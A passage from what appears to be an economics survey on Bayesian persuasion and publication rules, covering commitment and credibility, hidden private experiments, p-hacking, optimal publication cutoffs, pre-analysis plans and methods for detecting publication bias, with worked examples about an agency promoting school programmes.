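A less trustworthy agency has to publish more failures to keep silence persuasive. When credibility is just below 0.7, even publishing every failure is not enough, and adoption drops from 51 to 30 percent. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever commitment has any value to the sponsor, trust collapses in this way for some prior and some level of credibility. They also show that a sudden drop right at full credibility happens only in rare special cases, so a sponsor that is almost certain to keep its word usually loses little.

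The last column of the table shows that schools do best when they trust the agency least. Distrust can help the audience even when the sponsor can also invent messages, as in the central bank example. When the report is fully credible, the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. When the bank resists the leader with probability 2/3, she orders a fully revealing report, because the firm would not believe good news otherwise, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If the bank were any weaker, the leader could not persuade the firm to make a large investment.

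The case for helping a planner commit is therefore much weaker when the planner has its own agenda. When an aligned planner makes a promise, it leads to research that benefits schools. The agency's promise raises the value of a trial to the agency from 0.3 adoptions to 0.6, so the agency may pay for an expensive trial that it would otherwise skip. But in this example, schools learn nothing useful from a trial run only because of the promise.

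### Replacing the promise with a count

Schools may be able to count how often the agency sends each message even if they cannot check how it handled any one result. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, suppose that the audience sees how often the sponsor sends each message but not how it assigns messages to results. A rule is credible if the sponsor cannot gain by reassigning messages while keeping their frequencies the same.

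A used-car seller fails this test. Of her cars, 30 percent are good, and buyers want a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. She gains 2 from selling any car, 1 from keeping a good one and nothing from keeping a bad one. If she could commit to a grading scheme, she would pass all the good cars and three sevenths of the bad ones, sell 60 percent of her stock and gain an average of 1.2 per car. Without commitment, she could pass the same number of cars but choose only bad ones, keep the good ones and gain 1.5 per car. Buyers foresee this, so no grading scheme lets her sell a car. A college that grades its students does not have this problem if it gains more from placing a strong student than a weak one, because swapping their grades would hurt it.

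A sponsor that cares only about the audience's action, and not about the state, gains nothing from any swap. Lin and Liu conclude that every disclosure rule is credible for such a sponsor, as long as the frequencies are public. The agency in the adoption example is such a sponsor. If schools know that it ran 100 trials and see 40 published failures, the other 60 programmes must include all 30 successes, assuming the published results are genuine. When a trial has two possible results, the count alone therefore replaces the agency's promise, provided schools know how many trials there were.

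### Persuasion without any promise

Other work shows that a sponsor can sometimes do without both the promise and the count, and Kamenica and Gentzkow had already noted one way. Suppose the agency publicly chooses the design of its trial and can withhold the result but not falsify it. It can commission a lenient trial, which fails four sevenths of the programmes that don't work and passes all the others. Schools know that a result exists, so they treat silence as a fail, and the agency publishes every pass. Adoption is again 60 percent. The agency now manipulates the design of the trial instead of the publication decision, so a rule that forced it to publish everything would not prevent the manipulation.

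Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, go further and let the sponsor choose its experiments in private, run as many as its resources allow and choose which outcomes to reveal. They prove that the sponsor can still do as well in equilibrium as with full commitment if it can always run at least one experiment and the audience has some response that the sponsor likes no better than the actions it is trying to bring about. The audience discounts favourable outcomes, so the sponsor compensates by using a more demanding test. However, this equilibrium need not be the one that occurs. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, use a stricter definition of equilibrium and find conditions under which hidden extra experiments keep the sponsor below its commitment payoff.

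Arieli and Stewart also report a result by Titova and Zhang (2025) about a sponsor that holds genuine evidence and cares only about the audience's action. The sponsor can match its commitment payoff if some optimal rule involves no lottery and it would not gain from revealing the state instead. The rule in the adoption example fails these conditions because the agency hides three in seven failures at random. The rule for the reading programme meets them, since the agency lumps together all estimates above −0.21. It could truthfully announce that the estimate was above −0.21, and schools would adopt. An agency with a worse estimate could not truthfully say this, and schools would take its silence as bad news. Adoption would be 56 percent, the same as with commitment. If the agency had to choose between the full report and silence, adoption would be only 24 percent.

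A planner that can publish vague but true statements therefore has less need for commitment than one that must publish the whole result or nothing. A list of programmes with a low bar for entry is one such statement, so schools should find out how low the bar is before they draw conclusions from a programme's inclusion.

### Commitment in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, a working paper later published in *Econometrica*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) tested whether people use commitment as the theory predicts. They recruited 384 New York University undergraduates and re-paired them in each of 25 rounds. The computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, whatever the ball's colour.

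The sender first announced a plan that set the probability of each message if the ball was red and if it was blue. She then saw the ball and could secretly revise the plan. The message came from the original plan with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1, depending on the group, and everyone knew this probability. In half the groups, as under a publication rule, the sender could name the true colour or no colour, but not the wrong one. In the other half she could send any message.

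In theory, a sender whose plan binds her completely should get the receiver to guess red two thirds of the time, whether or not she can lie. If she cannot lie, she should do this by saying nothing about every red ball and half of the blue ones. If her plan seldom binds her, she should end up revealing everything if she cannot lie and conveying nothing if she can. Fréchette and colleagues measured the information in each sender's messages by the correlation, over the last ten rounds, between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would have made.

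| Chance that the plan binds | Cannot lie: predicted | Cannot lie: observed | Can lie: predicted | Can lie: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

As plans became more binding, senders who could not lie revealed less and those who could lie revealed more, as the theory predicts. Senders also departed from their plans in the predicted ways. When plans were binding 80 percent of the time, the original plans of senders who could lie had a correlation of 0.43, but the revisions they made after seeing the ball had a correlation of only 0.02. For senders who could not lie, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99, because once they saw a red ball they wanted to say so.

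Among senders who could not lie, moving from weak to full commitment lowered the correlation by only 0.13, instead of the predicted 0.50. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blind" senders, who planned as if they were not bound by their plans. A commitment-blind sender who can't lie announces every red ball. She would do better to stay silent about red balls, so that her silence about a blue ball could also mean red. Staying quiet about a success is an unintuitive way to sell something, and many students did not learn to do it in 25 rounds. A professional sponsor might, though its audience would know much less about its plan than these receivers did.

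With full commitment, the two sets of rules should have produced equally informative messages, but the correlation was 0.77 for senders who could not lie and 0.34 for those who could. The gap was about as wide when Fréchette and colleagues used the receivers' actual guesses instead of a perfect Bayesian's (0.68 against 0.22). They take this as a new argument for making it harder for senders to misreport what they know.

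## Researchers who hide or alter results

The planners discussed so far know which studies took place and what they found. But a researcher or sponsor who can run further studies in private may show only the ones that help her, and one who can adjust her analysis after seeing the data may report an estimate that the trial did not produce.

### Extra trials that nobody sees

Drug companies must register the trials they run to get a drug approved and report the results. They can run trials after approval without registering them, and they sometimes hide or delay bad results from these trials, although the law requires them to report those results. Dai and colleagues mention Merck, which held back post-approval trial data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

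In this model, a sender first runs one experiment in public. She then learns how many more she can run, a number the audience doesn't know, and runs them one after another in private. She cannot falsify results, but she can choose which ones to show.

Their main example has three possible actions, which we can apply to the agency that promotes school programmes. A school can ignore a programme, try it with one year group or adopt it throughout, and these are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the agency. The school tries the programme if it thinks the programme has at least a 1/3 chance of working, and adopts it throughout if the chance is at least 2/3.

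Suppose 20 percent of programmes work. If the agency could not run private trials, its best public trial would pass every working programme and half of the others. Sixty percent of programmes would pass, and each of these would have a 1/3 chance of working. Schools would therefore try them, and the agency would get 1.2 per programme, compared with 0.6 under full disclosure.

Suppose the agency runs a second, conclusive trial of a programme that has passed. If the programme works, the agency publishes the second result and the school moves from trying the programme to adopting it. If it doesn't work, the agency publishes nothing and the school still tries it. Schools that suspect this will take silence after a pass as evidence against the programme, so a programme that was exactly at the 1/3 threshold drops below it.

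Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible if the sender would gain by proving that one of the states the audience still thinks possible is the true one. In the example, beliefs strictly between 0 and 2/3 are non-credible. At 0 the agency has no good news left to reveal, and from 2/3 upwards the school already takes the agency's favourite action.

Their Theorem 1 applies when the sender always prefers higher actions and the audience finds higher actions more attractive in higher states. If the sender's best experiment under full commitment leads only to credible beliefs, some equilibrium gives her the full-commitment payoff, however uncertain the audience is about her private experiments. If it leads to even one non-credible belief, every equilibrium gives her less than that payoff under some forms of this uncertainty.

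This problem does not arise when the audience faces a yes-or-no choice. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge either certain of innocence or just willing to convict, and once the judge is willing to convict, the prosecutor gains nothing by making him more confident of guilt. Hidden trials therefore threaten a sponsor's ability to persuade when the audience can respond by degrees.

The proof compares senders who can run different numbers of experiments. A sender who can run one more experiment than another can copy the other, then run a conclusive experiment whenever the audience holds a non-credible belief and publish the result only if it is good news. Her payoff must therefore be higher by some minimum amount. If every sender did nearly as well as under full commitment, these gains would add up, and with enough possible numbers of experiments the total would exceed the highest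 payoff anyone can get.

### Why the audience must be uncertain

Schools' suspicion does not hurt the agency if they know exactly how many private trials it can run. If they know it can run exactly one, the agency can run an uninformative trial and publish it. Schools then know it is not hiding another trial, and the agency gets its payoff of 1.2. Dai and colleagues prove that whenever the audience knows the number of trials the sender can run, she gets her full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

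The loss appears when half of the agencies can run one private trial, half can run none, and schools cannot tell which is which. An agency that can run none cannot prove it. To keep schools trying programmes that pass the public trial and have no further results reported, the agency has to make that trial stricter. Its best option is to pass all the working programmes and about 31 percent of the others. An agency with a private trial then uses it to raise schools' belief that a programme works to 2/3 for some of those that passed. Schools that hear nothing more about a programme are just willing to try it. The average payoff is 1.05 instead of 1.2.

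In this example, uncertainty between two possible numbers of experiments is enough to cause a loss, but this isn't always so. In another example from Dai and colleagues, the best experiment under full commitment leads the audience to one of two non-credible beliefs with equal probability. A sender who can run one private experiment uses it to produce the higher belief, and her silence, combined with that of senders who can run none, produces the lower one, so she loses nothing. Dai and colleagues also show that the loss is small if the audience is nearly sure how many experiments the sender can run. But if that number has no upper limit, there is also an equilibrium in which the audience treats every gap in the evidence as the worst possible news, and the sender does no better than by revealing everything.

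### What the audience may believe about unexpected evidence

Arieli and Stewart seem to reach the opposite conclusion with a similar model, in which even the first experiment is private. In their basic construction, the sender repeats one experiment as often as she can and publishes only the best outcome.

In one example, a product is good with probability 1/2, and buyers want it only if that chance is at least 3/4. Under full commitment, the seller would use a test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. Suppose instead that she can hide failed tests. She can run one test for certain, and after each test she has an even chance of being able to run another. She then uses a test that passes every good product but only a fifth of the bad ones. Because she can try again after a failure, a third of bad products still pass eventually. Buyers know this, so when they see a pass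 they put the chance of a good product at 0.75, rather than the 0.83 that a single test would imply. The seller makes as many sales as under full commitment.

That example has a yes-or-no choice, so the two papers give the same result for it. They give different results in cases like the three-action one, because Arieli and Stewart's main result allows the audience to believe anything after a disclosure it did not expect. If the agency unexpectedly published proof that a programme worked, schools could respond as if it did not, and the agency would then have no reason to look for proof. Dai and colleagues require the audience to rule out any state that the evidence rules out. Arieli and Stewart add this requirement in an extension in their latest draft, and find that when the sender cares only about the audience's action, their condition for full success is the same as Dai and colleagues'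 credibility condition.

Arieli and Stewart partly defend the weaker requirement by pointing out that the two requirements would be equivalent if no experiment could be fully conclusive. Real trials always leave some doubt, and an unexpected success may be a sign that the sender ran many trials and hid the failures. Still, a school that saw a large, successful trial would be unlikely to conclude that the programme was useless, so the loss that Dai and colleagues describe seems the more realistic prediction for choices that are a matter of degree.

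Both models assume that the sender's experiments are free, although Dai and colleagues show that their results still hold if experiments have a small cost. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, study a sender who experiments in private, one step at a time, and can reveal as many outcomes as she likes. In every equilibrium where neither side could do better without the other doing worse, the sender persuades the audience less often than she would with public experiments, and the audience gets better information.

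The cost of testing helps to explain why. Suppose the agency faces a yes-or-no choice and can repeat a test that passes every working programme and a share f of the others. Each test costs it 0.05 of an adoption. After a failure, another attempt brings an expected f adoptions. If f is above 0.05, the agency therefore keeps trying until it gets a pass, and schools learn nothing from that pass. A pass is convincing only if f is at most 0.05, a much stricter standard than the 3/7 that a fully committed agency would choose when 30 percent of programmes work. If an adoption were worth twice as much to the agency, the limit on f would halve to 0.025. Felgenhauer and Loerke likewise find that the audience's decisions improve as the sender has more at stake.

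In Felgenhauer and Schulte's *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014), the sender collects signals she cannot design and persuades by showing enough favourable ones. If there is a limit to how many she can show and she has too much at stake, no evidence she can present is convincing.

### Trying again and adjusting

A milder way for researchers to get a better result is to reanalyse the data they already have. Working on a result until it is statistically significant is called p-hacking. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, distinguish two kinds. Fast p-hacking means drawing a new estimate, for example by repeating an experiment and discarding the first attempt. Slow p-hacking means moving an estimate a little at a time, by redefining an outlier or transforming a variable.

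Bias here means how far published estimates are from the truth on average. For a given publication rule, fast p-hacking always increases the bias that selective publication causes. Slow p-hacking increases it when journals favour significant results only mildly, but reduces it when the preference is strong.

The running example shows how cheating can reduce bias. When the true effect is 1 and the planner publishes only estimates at least 1.41 away from zero, published estimates average 1.99. If researchers can move an estimate by up to 0.5, those who found between 0.91 and 1.41 will report 1.41. These reports are inflated, but they are closer to 1 than most unaltered estimates that meet the cutoff, so the published average falls to 1.67.

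Cai and colleagues fitted their model to existing collections of studies and found that p-hacking may have removed as much as 54 percent of the bias in research on behavioural nudges. In research on development aid and growth, it seems to have added 27 percent to the bias. They describe this evidence as suggestive and do not recommend p-hacking, because average bias is only one of the harms. In the running example, a study of a programme with no effect is published 16 percent of the time if researchers are honest and 36 percent of the time if they can alter their estimates.

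### A cutoff that researchers can reach

Jagadeesan and Viviano ask what the planner should do about slow p-hacking. In their model, a researcher sees her true estimate X₀, chooses β, and reports X₀ + β. The planner sees only the report. Each unit by which she moves the estimate lowers her payoff by h, measured as a share of what a publication is worth to her. This loss represents the time the change takes and the risk to her reputation. The audience doesn't know that she may have altered the result.

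Take h = 2, so that a shift of 0.5 costs as much as a publication is worth, and assume for now that the trial is already done and its research cost spent. Schools that read a report of X₀ + β move to half of it, although half of X₀ would be best. Publishing with probability p therefore brings an expected net gain of

p × [(X₀² − β²)/4 − 0.5]

A sharp cutoff gives researchers just below it a reason to cheat. If the planner publishes every report of at least 1.41, a researcher with an estimate of 1 gives up 0.83 to move it to the cutoff and still comes out 0.17 ahead. Everyone with an estimate between 0.91 and 1.41 does the same, so reports pile up at the cutoff, a pattern called bunching. As a result, the planner publishes 52 percent of results instead of 32 percent, and its net gain falls from 0.242 to 0.205.

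The planner can remove the motive to alter results by publishing some results below the cutoff at random. Suppose the chance of publication rises steadily from 0 at an estimate of 0.91 to 1 at 1.41. Moving an estimate up by 0.1 then raises the chance of publication by 0.2, but the researcher also loses 0.2 by altering it, so researchers do no better by altering results than by reporting honestly. But the planner publishes 41 percent of results, many of them dull, and gains 0.231.

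Raising the whole schedule saves attention. The best rule of this kind has the same slope but starts at about 1.26 and reaches certainty at about 1.76. Jagadeesan and Viviano prove that the optimal rule always has this form. In general, with a cutoff X* and a cost h, it publishes a report X with probability

- 1 if |X| is at least X*,
- 1 − h·(X* − |X|) if |X| is less than 1/h below X*,
- 0 otherwise.

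| Rule | Results published | Results altered | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 1.41, honest researchers | 32% | 0 | 0.242 |
| Cutoff at 1.41 | 52% | 20% | 0.205 |
| Chance rises from 0.91 to 1.41 | 41% | 0 | 0.231 |
| Chance rises from 1.26 to 1.76 | 32% | 10% | 0.241 |
| Cutoff at 1.91 | 32% | 14% | 0.239 |

Under the optimal rule, the planner still publishes some results between 1.26 and 1.41, even though they are not worth the schools' attention, because the chance of publication must not rise faster than the cost of cheating. To give an estimate of 1.5 a reasonable chance of publication, the planner must also give an estimate of 1.35 a chance, though a slightly smaller one.

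Some manipulation also remains, and it benefits the planner. A researcher who honestly reports an estimate of 1.5 has only about a 49 percent chance of publication, although the planner would like to publish her result for certain. If she reports 1.72 instead, her chance rises to 92 percent. The schools lose only 0.012 from the resulting error, because the loss from a small shift is proportional to its square. Publishing the result is worth about 0.06 after accounting for the attention it takes. She is indifferent between the two reports, and Jagadeesan and Viviano assume that she picks the one the planner prefers.

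The last row of the table shows a simpler rule than theirs. If a researcher will move her estimate by at most 0.5, the planner can raise its sharp cutoff by 0.5 and publish exactly the results it wanted, though somewhat inflated. This gains almost as much as the optimal rule and involves no lottery. The simple rule does worse when results are easier to alter, and its gain falls to about 0.22 at h = 1.

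Both rules require the planner to commit in advance, but commitment matters more for the lottery. Once a report arrives, the planner would rather withhold a 1.3 and publish a 1.6 for certain. If researchers expected it to do this, they would go back to bunching at 1.41. As with any lottery, outsiders could not easily check that the planner had kept to it.

### The calibration to medical journals

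To estimate how easily researchers can alter results, Jagadeesan and Viviano used about 800,000 t-statistics that other researchers had extracted by computer from medical and pharmaceutical articles. In their theory, h measures how hard results are to alter, and researchers whose t-statistics fall less than 1/h below a sharp publication cutoff raise them to the cutoff. A cutoff at 2.33 should therefore leave a gap of width 1/h in the distribution of reported t-statistics. They saw a discontinuity between about 2 and 2.3, so 1/h is about 0.3 and h is about 3.33. This implies that a researcher would raise a t-statistic by up to about 0.3 to get published.

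This estimate is rough because a gap below a cutoff can also appear when journals reject results below it or researchers never submit them. Jagadeesan and Viviano assume that every study eventually appears somewhere. If that assumption is wrong, some of the gap comes from selection, and altering results is harder than they estimate.

As in their calibration to economics papers, they took the prior variance from the spread of the t-statistics and set the publication cost to reproduce a familiar cutoff. They did this for both 1.96 (the 5 percent test) and 2.33, which they treat as the 1 percent test.

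| Cutoff without manipulation | Cutoff for certain publication | Published under the optimal rule | Published under the old cutoff, as reported | Published under the old cutoff, using the estimated prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 2.26 | 29% | 10% | 37% |
| 2.33 | 2.63 | 21% | 4% | 28% |

Jagadeesan and Viviano conclude that medical journals should raise the cutoff above which a result is certain to be published, yet publish far more results, over 20 percent instead of 4 percent. The claim that they should publish more depends on comparing percentages calculated under different assumptions about treatment effects. The 4 percent is the chance that a treatment with no effect produces a t-statistic above 2.03, which a researcher could then push to 2.33. The 21 percent is an average over all the effects that the estimated prior allows. Under that same prior, journals using the old cutoff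 would publish 28 percent of results, as the last column shows, so they would publish fewer under the optimal rule.

The new cutoffs are also slightly too high. Each is the old one plus 0.30, the furthest that any researcher would move her result. By Jagadeesan and Viviano's theorem, the best cutoff is below that limit. At the limit, the planner would publish nothing below the old cutoff. Solving the conditions in their proof gives cutoffs of about 2.18 and 2.56, with a small chance of publication just below the old cutoffs of 1.96 and 2.33. Their advice to raise the cutoffs still holds after both corrections.

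They suggest that editors compute a "significance score", which is the chance of publication under the optimal rule. With their figures for the 5 percent test, a t-statistic of 2.1 scores 0.47. An editor could weigh the score alongside other considerations, but the theory supports using it only as the probability of publication, which would mean drawing lots to decide.

### Readers who take results at face value

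In Jagadeesan and Viviano's model, the audience applies Bayes' rule to each published estimate as if nobody had altered it. A fully Bayesian reader who knew the publication rule and the researcher's costs would expect manipulation and allow for it. The models of hidden experiments instead assume that the audience fully anticipates the sender's strategy. The two approaches reach different conclusions partly because of these assumptions.

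Under the sharp cutoff at 1.91, schools that take a report of exactly 1.91 at face value form a best guess of 0.96. An alert school knows that researchers with any estimate from 1.41 to 1.91 report this number, and that their true estimates average 1.65, so its best guess is 0.82. The only remaining loss is that it cannot tell those estimates apart. This loss is very small, and the planner's net gain rises from 0.239 to 0.241. The optimal rule achieves the same gain with trusting readers, so there is almost no reason to use the lottery when readers are alert.

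Alert readers barely help a planner who keeps the cutoff at 1.41. They would discount reports at the cutoff, but the planner would still publish 52 percent of results, and the planner's gain would rise only from 0.205 to 0.208. Most of the harm in that case comes from wasted attention, so the advice to raise the cutoff holds whether or not readers are alert.

Real readers probably fall in between. The subjects in Farina and colleagues' experiment discounted selected evidence too little even when they knew how many balls the sender could choose from, and readers of a journal rarely know how far an author could have moved her estimate. Someone who pools published estimates is even worse off, because she may never learn which of them came from a journal with a cutoff. A planner who expects trusting readers has some reason to prefer rules under which researchers alter their results less, although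 they alter them only a little less under the lottery than under the higher cutoff.

### Pre-analysis plans

A planner can also try to prevent manipulation by requiring a pre-analysis plan. Before she sees the data, the researcher writes down which outcomes she will study and how she will analyse them. If she has to follow the plan, she cannot adjust the result afterwards.

Jagadeesan and Viviano compare an experiment with a binding plan, which costs the researcher k, with a study of existing data that costs her nothing but that she can manipulate. In their Proposition 9, the planner should prefer the experiment if the ex post rule rewards the researcher enough to run it. Otherwise, the planner should prefer the manipulable study once the loss from publishing dull results to get her to run the experiment exceeds (1 + 2hS)/h², where S is the standard error.

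That condition is sufficient but very loose. In the running example it never applies, because the bound is 1.25 and the planner can never lose more than 0.24 from paying the researcher. A direct comparison is more useful. The planner gains 0.241 from the manipulable study under the optimal rule, and gains more from the experiment only when k is below about 0.35. At k = 0.5 the gain from the experiment is 0.214, so the planner does better with the existing data, even though researchers will alter some of the results.

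This comparison mostly reflects the cost of a new experiment, not the plan itself. It also assumes that existing data are as precise as the experiment and that manipulation is their only source of bias. To isolate the value of the plan, suppose the same trial costs the researcher 0.5 with or without a plan. Without one, the planner can let the chance of publication rise gradually so that the researcher has no reason to cheat, and set the schedule so that she just covers her cost. The planner then gains 0.212. A plan that cost nothing to write would raise this gain to 0.214. Requiring a plan would be worthwhile only if it added less than about 0.01 to her research cost. If altering results were four times easier (h = 0.5), a plan would be worth up to 0.10 of extra cost.

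These figures depend on the planner knowing h and adjusting its rule accordingly. A journal that keeps a sharp cutoff and ignores manipulation would gain more from plans. Plans also protect readers who want to use the estimates for purposes other than the decision at hand.

*Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) gives a different argument for pre-analysis plans, based on what the decision-maker can verify. In an earlier version, *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans* (2022), the decision-maker first commits to a rule that turns reported statistics into a decision. An analyst then chooses a plan, sees the data and reports some of the statistics. The decision-maker cannot check whether the analyst left any out, and the two may want different decisions.

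If the analyst can say nothing before she sees the data, the decision-maker has to give up many good rules because the analyst could defeat them by reporting selectively. A message sent in advance makes more rules workable and lets the decision-maker use what the analyst knows. Suppose a trial measures reading and spelling, and a funder will pay for the programme if a test at the 5 percent level shows an improvement. If the two results are independent, an analyst who reports whichever looks better has almost a 10 percent chance of passing a useless programme. The funder could make the test stricter, so that a useless programme passes only 5 percent of the time. If the programme improves reading by 2.5 standard errors and does nothing for spelling, the stricter test detects the improvement 71 percent of the time. If the analyst knows that the effect should be in reading and names reading in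 advance, the ordinary test detects it 80 percent of the time.

For hypothesis tests, Kasy and Spiess show that the best rule requires the analyst to register a valid test in advance and treats any statistic she then fails to report as having the worst possible value. If she registers a test of reading and spelling together and later says that the spelling scores are missing, the funder assumes the worst possible scores, so she never gains by losing data. The rule forces unravelling by imposing the scepticism about unreported results that laboratory subjects fail to show. It is harsh on an analyst who really lost her spelling scores, but without it the funder could not trust any claim that data were missing.

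Kasy and Spiess acknowledge the criticism that pre-analysis plans are burdensome and can prevent valid discoveries. A researcher with one plan and one test may see something in her data that she could not have foreseen. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) models a researcher who registers the analysis that looks best given her prior beliefs, learns from the data that another would have been better, and reports both. Researchers lack the time to anticipate every such case and write down a response. For one project, researchers registered ten more plans, totaling 368 pages, just to study new outcomes in follow-up papers.

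## Publication commitments in practice

Journals seldom announce rules like those described so far. Outsiders who want to know how strongly a journal selects can usually see only the studies it published, not those it rejected or those nobody submitted.

### Inferring a rule from published studies

Andrews and Kasy found two ways to work backwards from published results to the rule behind them. One uses replications, in which a new team repeats a published experiment on new subjects. If journals ignored results, experiments with a t-statistic of 2.5 in the original and 1 in the replication would be as common as experiments with 1 in the original and 2.5 in the replication, since the two runs differ only in luck. If journals favour significant results, pairs that start at 2.5 will outnumber pairs that start at 1, and the imbalance measures the preference:

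(pairs with original b, replication a) / (pairs with original a, replication b) = p(b) / p(a)

where p is the chance of publication. If there are twenty pairs that fall from 2.5 to 1 for every one that rises from 1 to 2.5, a result of 2.5 is twenty times as likely to appear in print. The method requires that replications come out whatever they show. That is plausible for the two projects Andrews and Kasy used, because each team repeated a whole set of experiments and reported them together.

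The other method needs only published estimates and their standard errors. If small and large studies of a topic cover the same range of true effects, the estimates from small studies should resemble those from large ones with extra noise added. A gap among the small studies where insignificant estimates should be is a sign of selection. The method fails if researchers run larger studies where they expect smaller effects. For the laboratory experiments, Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to the same papers and got similar answers.

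The table gives the chance of publication relative to a result that is significant at the 5 percent level.

| Literature | Result | From replications | From published estimates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 economics experiments | not significant at 5 percent | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| 73 psychology studies | not significant at 10 percent | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 73 psychology studies | significant at 10 percent but not at 5 | 0.205 | 0.306 |
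| 37 studies of the minimum wage | not significant at 5 percent | – | about 0.3 |
| 20 studies of deworming | not significant at 5 percent | – | 2.5 |

The minimum wage figure is relative to significant estimates of job losses. The deworming figure has a standard error of 1.9, so it is compatible with no selection. The economics figure overstates selection by journals because it also reflects the replication team's choice of the most important significant finding from each paper.

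Correcting for selection of this strength makes many more of the experiments' confidence intervals include zero. The number rises from two to 12 of the 18 intervals in economics, and from 11 to 45 of the 73 in psychology.

None of this is evidence against selection as such, since the ex post optimal rule also publishes nothing below its cutoff and would produce a relative chance near zero. The problem is where the cutoff falls. With the running example's prior variance and publication cost, the optimal cutoff for the t-statistic is 1.41 for a trial with a standard error of 1, 1.77 for a standard error of 0.5 and 7.1 for a standard error of 0.1. It equals 1.96 only at standard errors of about 0.43 and 2.35. In the economics experiments, the number of published results seems to jump at 1.96, and no plausible cost of attention would put the cutoff at the same place for experiments of every size.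 But Andrews and Kasy fixed the steps of their rule at the conventional significance levels before estimating the relative chances of publication, so we cannot tell from their estimates whether editors also require higher t-statistics from very large studies.

Both methods recover only relative chances of publication, but the supply of research depends on absolute chances. In the running example, 17 percent of trials would be significant. A journal that published all of them and 3 percent of the rest would give a researcher a 19 percent chance of publication. A journal that published a tenth as many of each kind would give her a 1.9 percent chance. Both would print the same mix of results, but a researcher with a research cost of 0.1 would work only for the first.

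The estimates also don't separate editors' decisions from researchers'. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) could separate them because it used a list of 221 survey experiments that an American programme had approved and run for researchers. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Most of the selection therefore happened before any editor saw a manuscript. In the models of the researcher's incentives, she pays the whole cost of a study before she knows the result. Here the programme paid for the data, and she did the work of writing only after she knew the result. To get null results from her, a journal would have to convince her at that point that it would accept them.

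### Selection that leaves no trace

Andrews and Kasy had to assume that selection takes a particular form. Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, studies what we can learn from the distribution of reported t-statistics without that kind of assumption. If researchers report everything, each t-statistic is a true effect, measured in standard errors, plus normally distributed noise. The noise smooths the distribution whatever the true effects are. A sharp cutoff leaves a jump, which cannot occur under full reporting, so an outsider with enough studies could detect either the ex post optimal rule or the constrained one.

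Other kinds of selection cannot be detected from the published estimates. Suppose the planner publishes each trial of the running example with a probability equal to the chance, given its estimate, that the programme does some good. An estimate of −1 is then published with probability 24 percent, an estimate of 0 with probability 50 percent and an estimate of 2 with probability 92 percent. Faridani proves that the published estimates will have exactly the same distribution as a complete record of trials in which every programme works. They average 0.80, while the true effects behind them average 0.40, and a third of the published programmes do harm. Knowing each study's standard error does not help the outsider detect the selection if the editor uses that information too.

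This editor differs from the one who applies a cutoff by using a lottery. The earlier objection to rules that involve chance was that nobody could check a single decision against them. With a lottery like this one, outsiders could study thousands of published results without detecting any selection.

Researchers who select among their own results can be equally hard to catch. Suppose a researcher measures the same effect n times independently and reports the highest t-statistic. If true effects vary from study to study, and the variation includes a normal component with a variance of at least 1 − 1/n, honest reporting could have produced the same distribution of results. The running example's prior variance of 1 meets this condition for any n. But if every treatment were useless, as in Sterling's example of fourteen trials, the reported results would vary too little to have been reported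 honestly. The best of eight tries at a zero effect has a variance of 0.37, while an honest t-statistic has a variance of at least 1.

A researcher can also report her estimate honestly but choose the smallest of several standard errors. If that halves the standard error, a third of useless treatments, instead of 5 percent, look significant, and the distribution again matches an honest literature about treatments with large and varied effects.

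Given enough data, Faridani's test will find every form of selection that leaves a trace. In 19,155 t-statistics from 641 articles in leading economics journals, it found distortions in all four research designs that the data covered, including randomised trials. In 17,680 tests from 5,310 large medical trials, it found none. The medical results may still have been selected in a way that leaves no trace, or by a share of researchers too small for any test to detect reliably when true effects vary. Even so, the finding is in tension with the calibration by Jagadeesan and Viviano, which uses a discontinuity in reported t-statistics to infer how easily medical researchers can alter their results. Both findings could be correct, because Jagadeesan and Viviano's data came from the text of articles and Faridani's medical data came from trials in systematic reviews.

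### Funders with a complete list

An outsider needs a list of the studies that took place to see what selection has removed, and some funders keep one. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every relevant trial run by two large American nudge units, which are teams that test small changes to letters, forms and reminders for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people, and most had never become an academic paper. DellaVigna and Linos compared them with 26 nudge trials from academic journals, which two earlier reviews had collected.

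In trials published in journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points on average, a one-third increase over the control group. In the nudge units' own records, the average increase was 1.4 points, or 8 percent. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the gap. Differences in the nudges and their settings explain most of the rest.

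A significance filter distorts results more when samples are small. The typical academic trial could reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.25. An estimate therefore had to reach 4.4 points to be significant, and a nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points could pass the filter only if chance made the effect look at least three times as large. The typical trial in the units could detect 0.8 points, and an estimate just under 0.6 was enough to be significant, so the same filter would have done little damage.

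The 70 percent figure depends on a model of which trials journals leave out, much like the one Andrews and Kasy use, so the comparison is imperfect. The lower figure doesn't depend on any model, because the units handed over the whole record.

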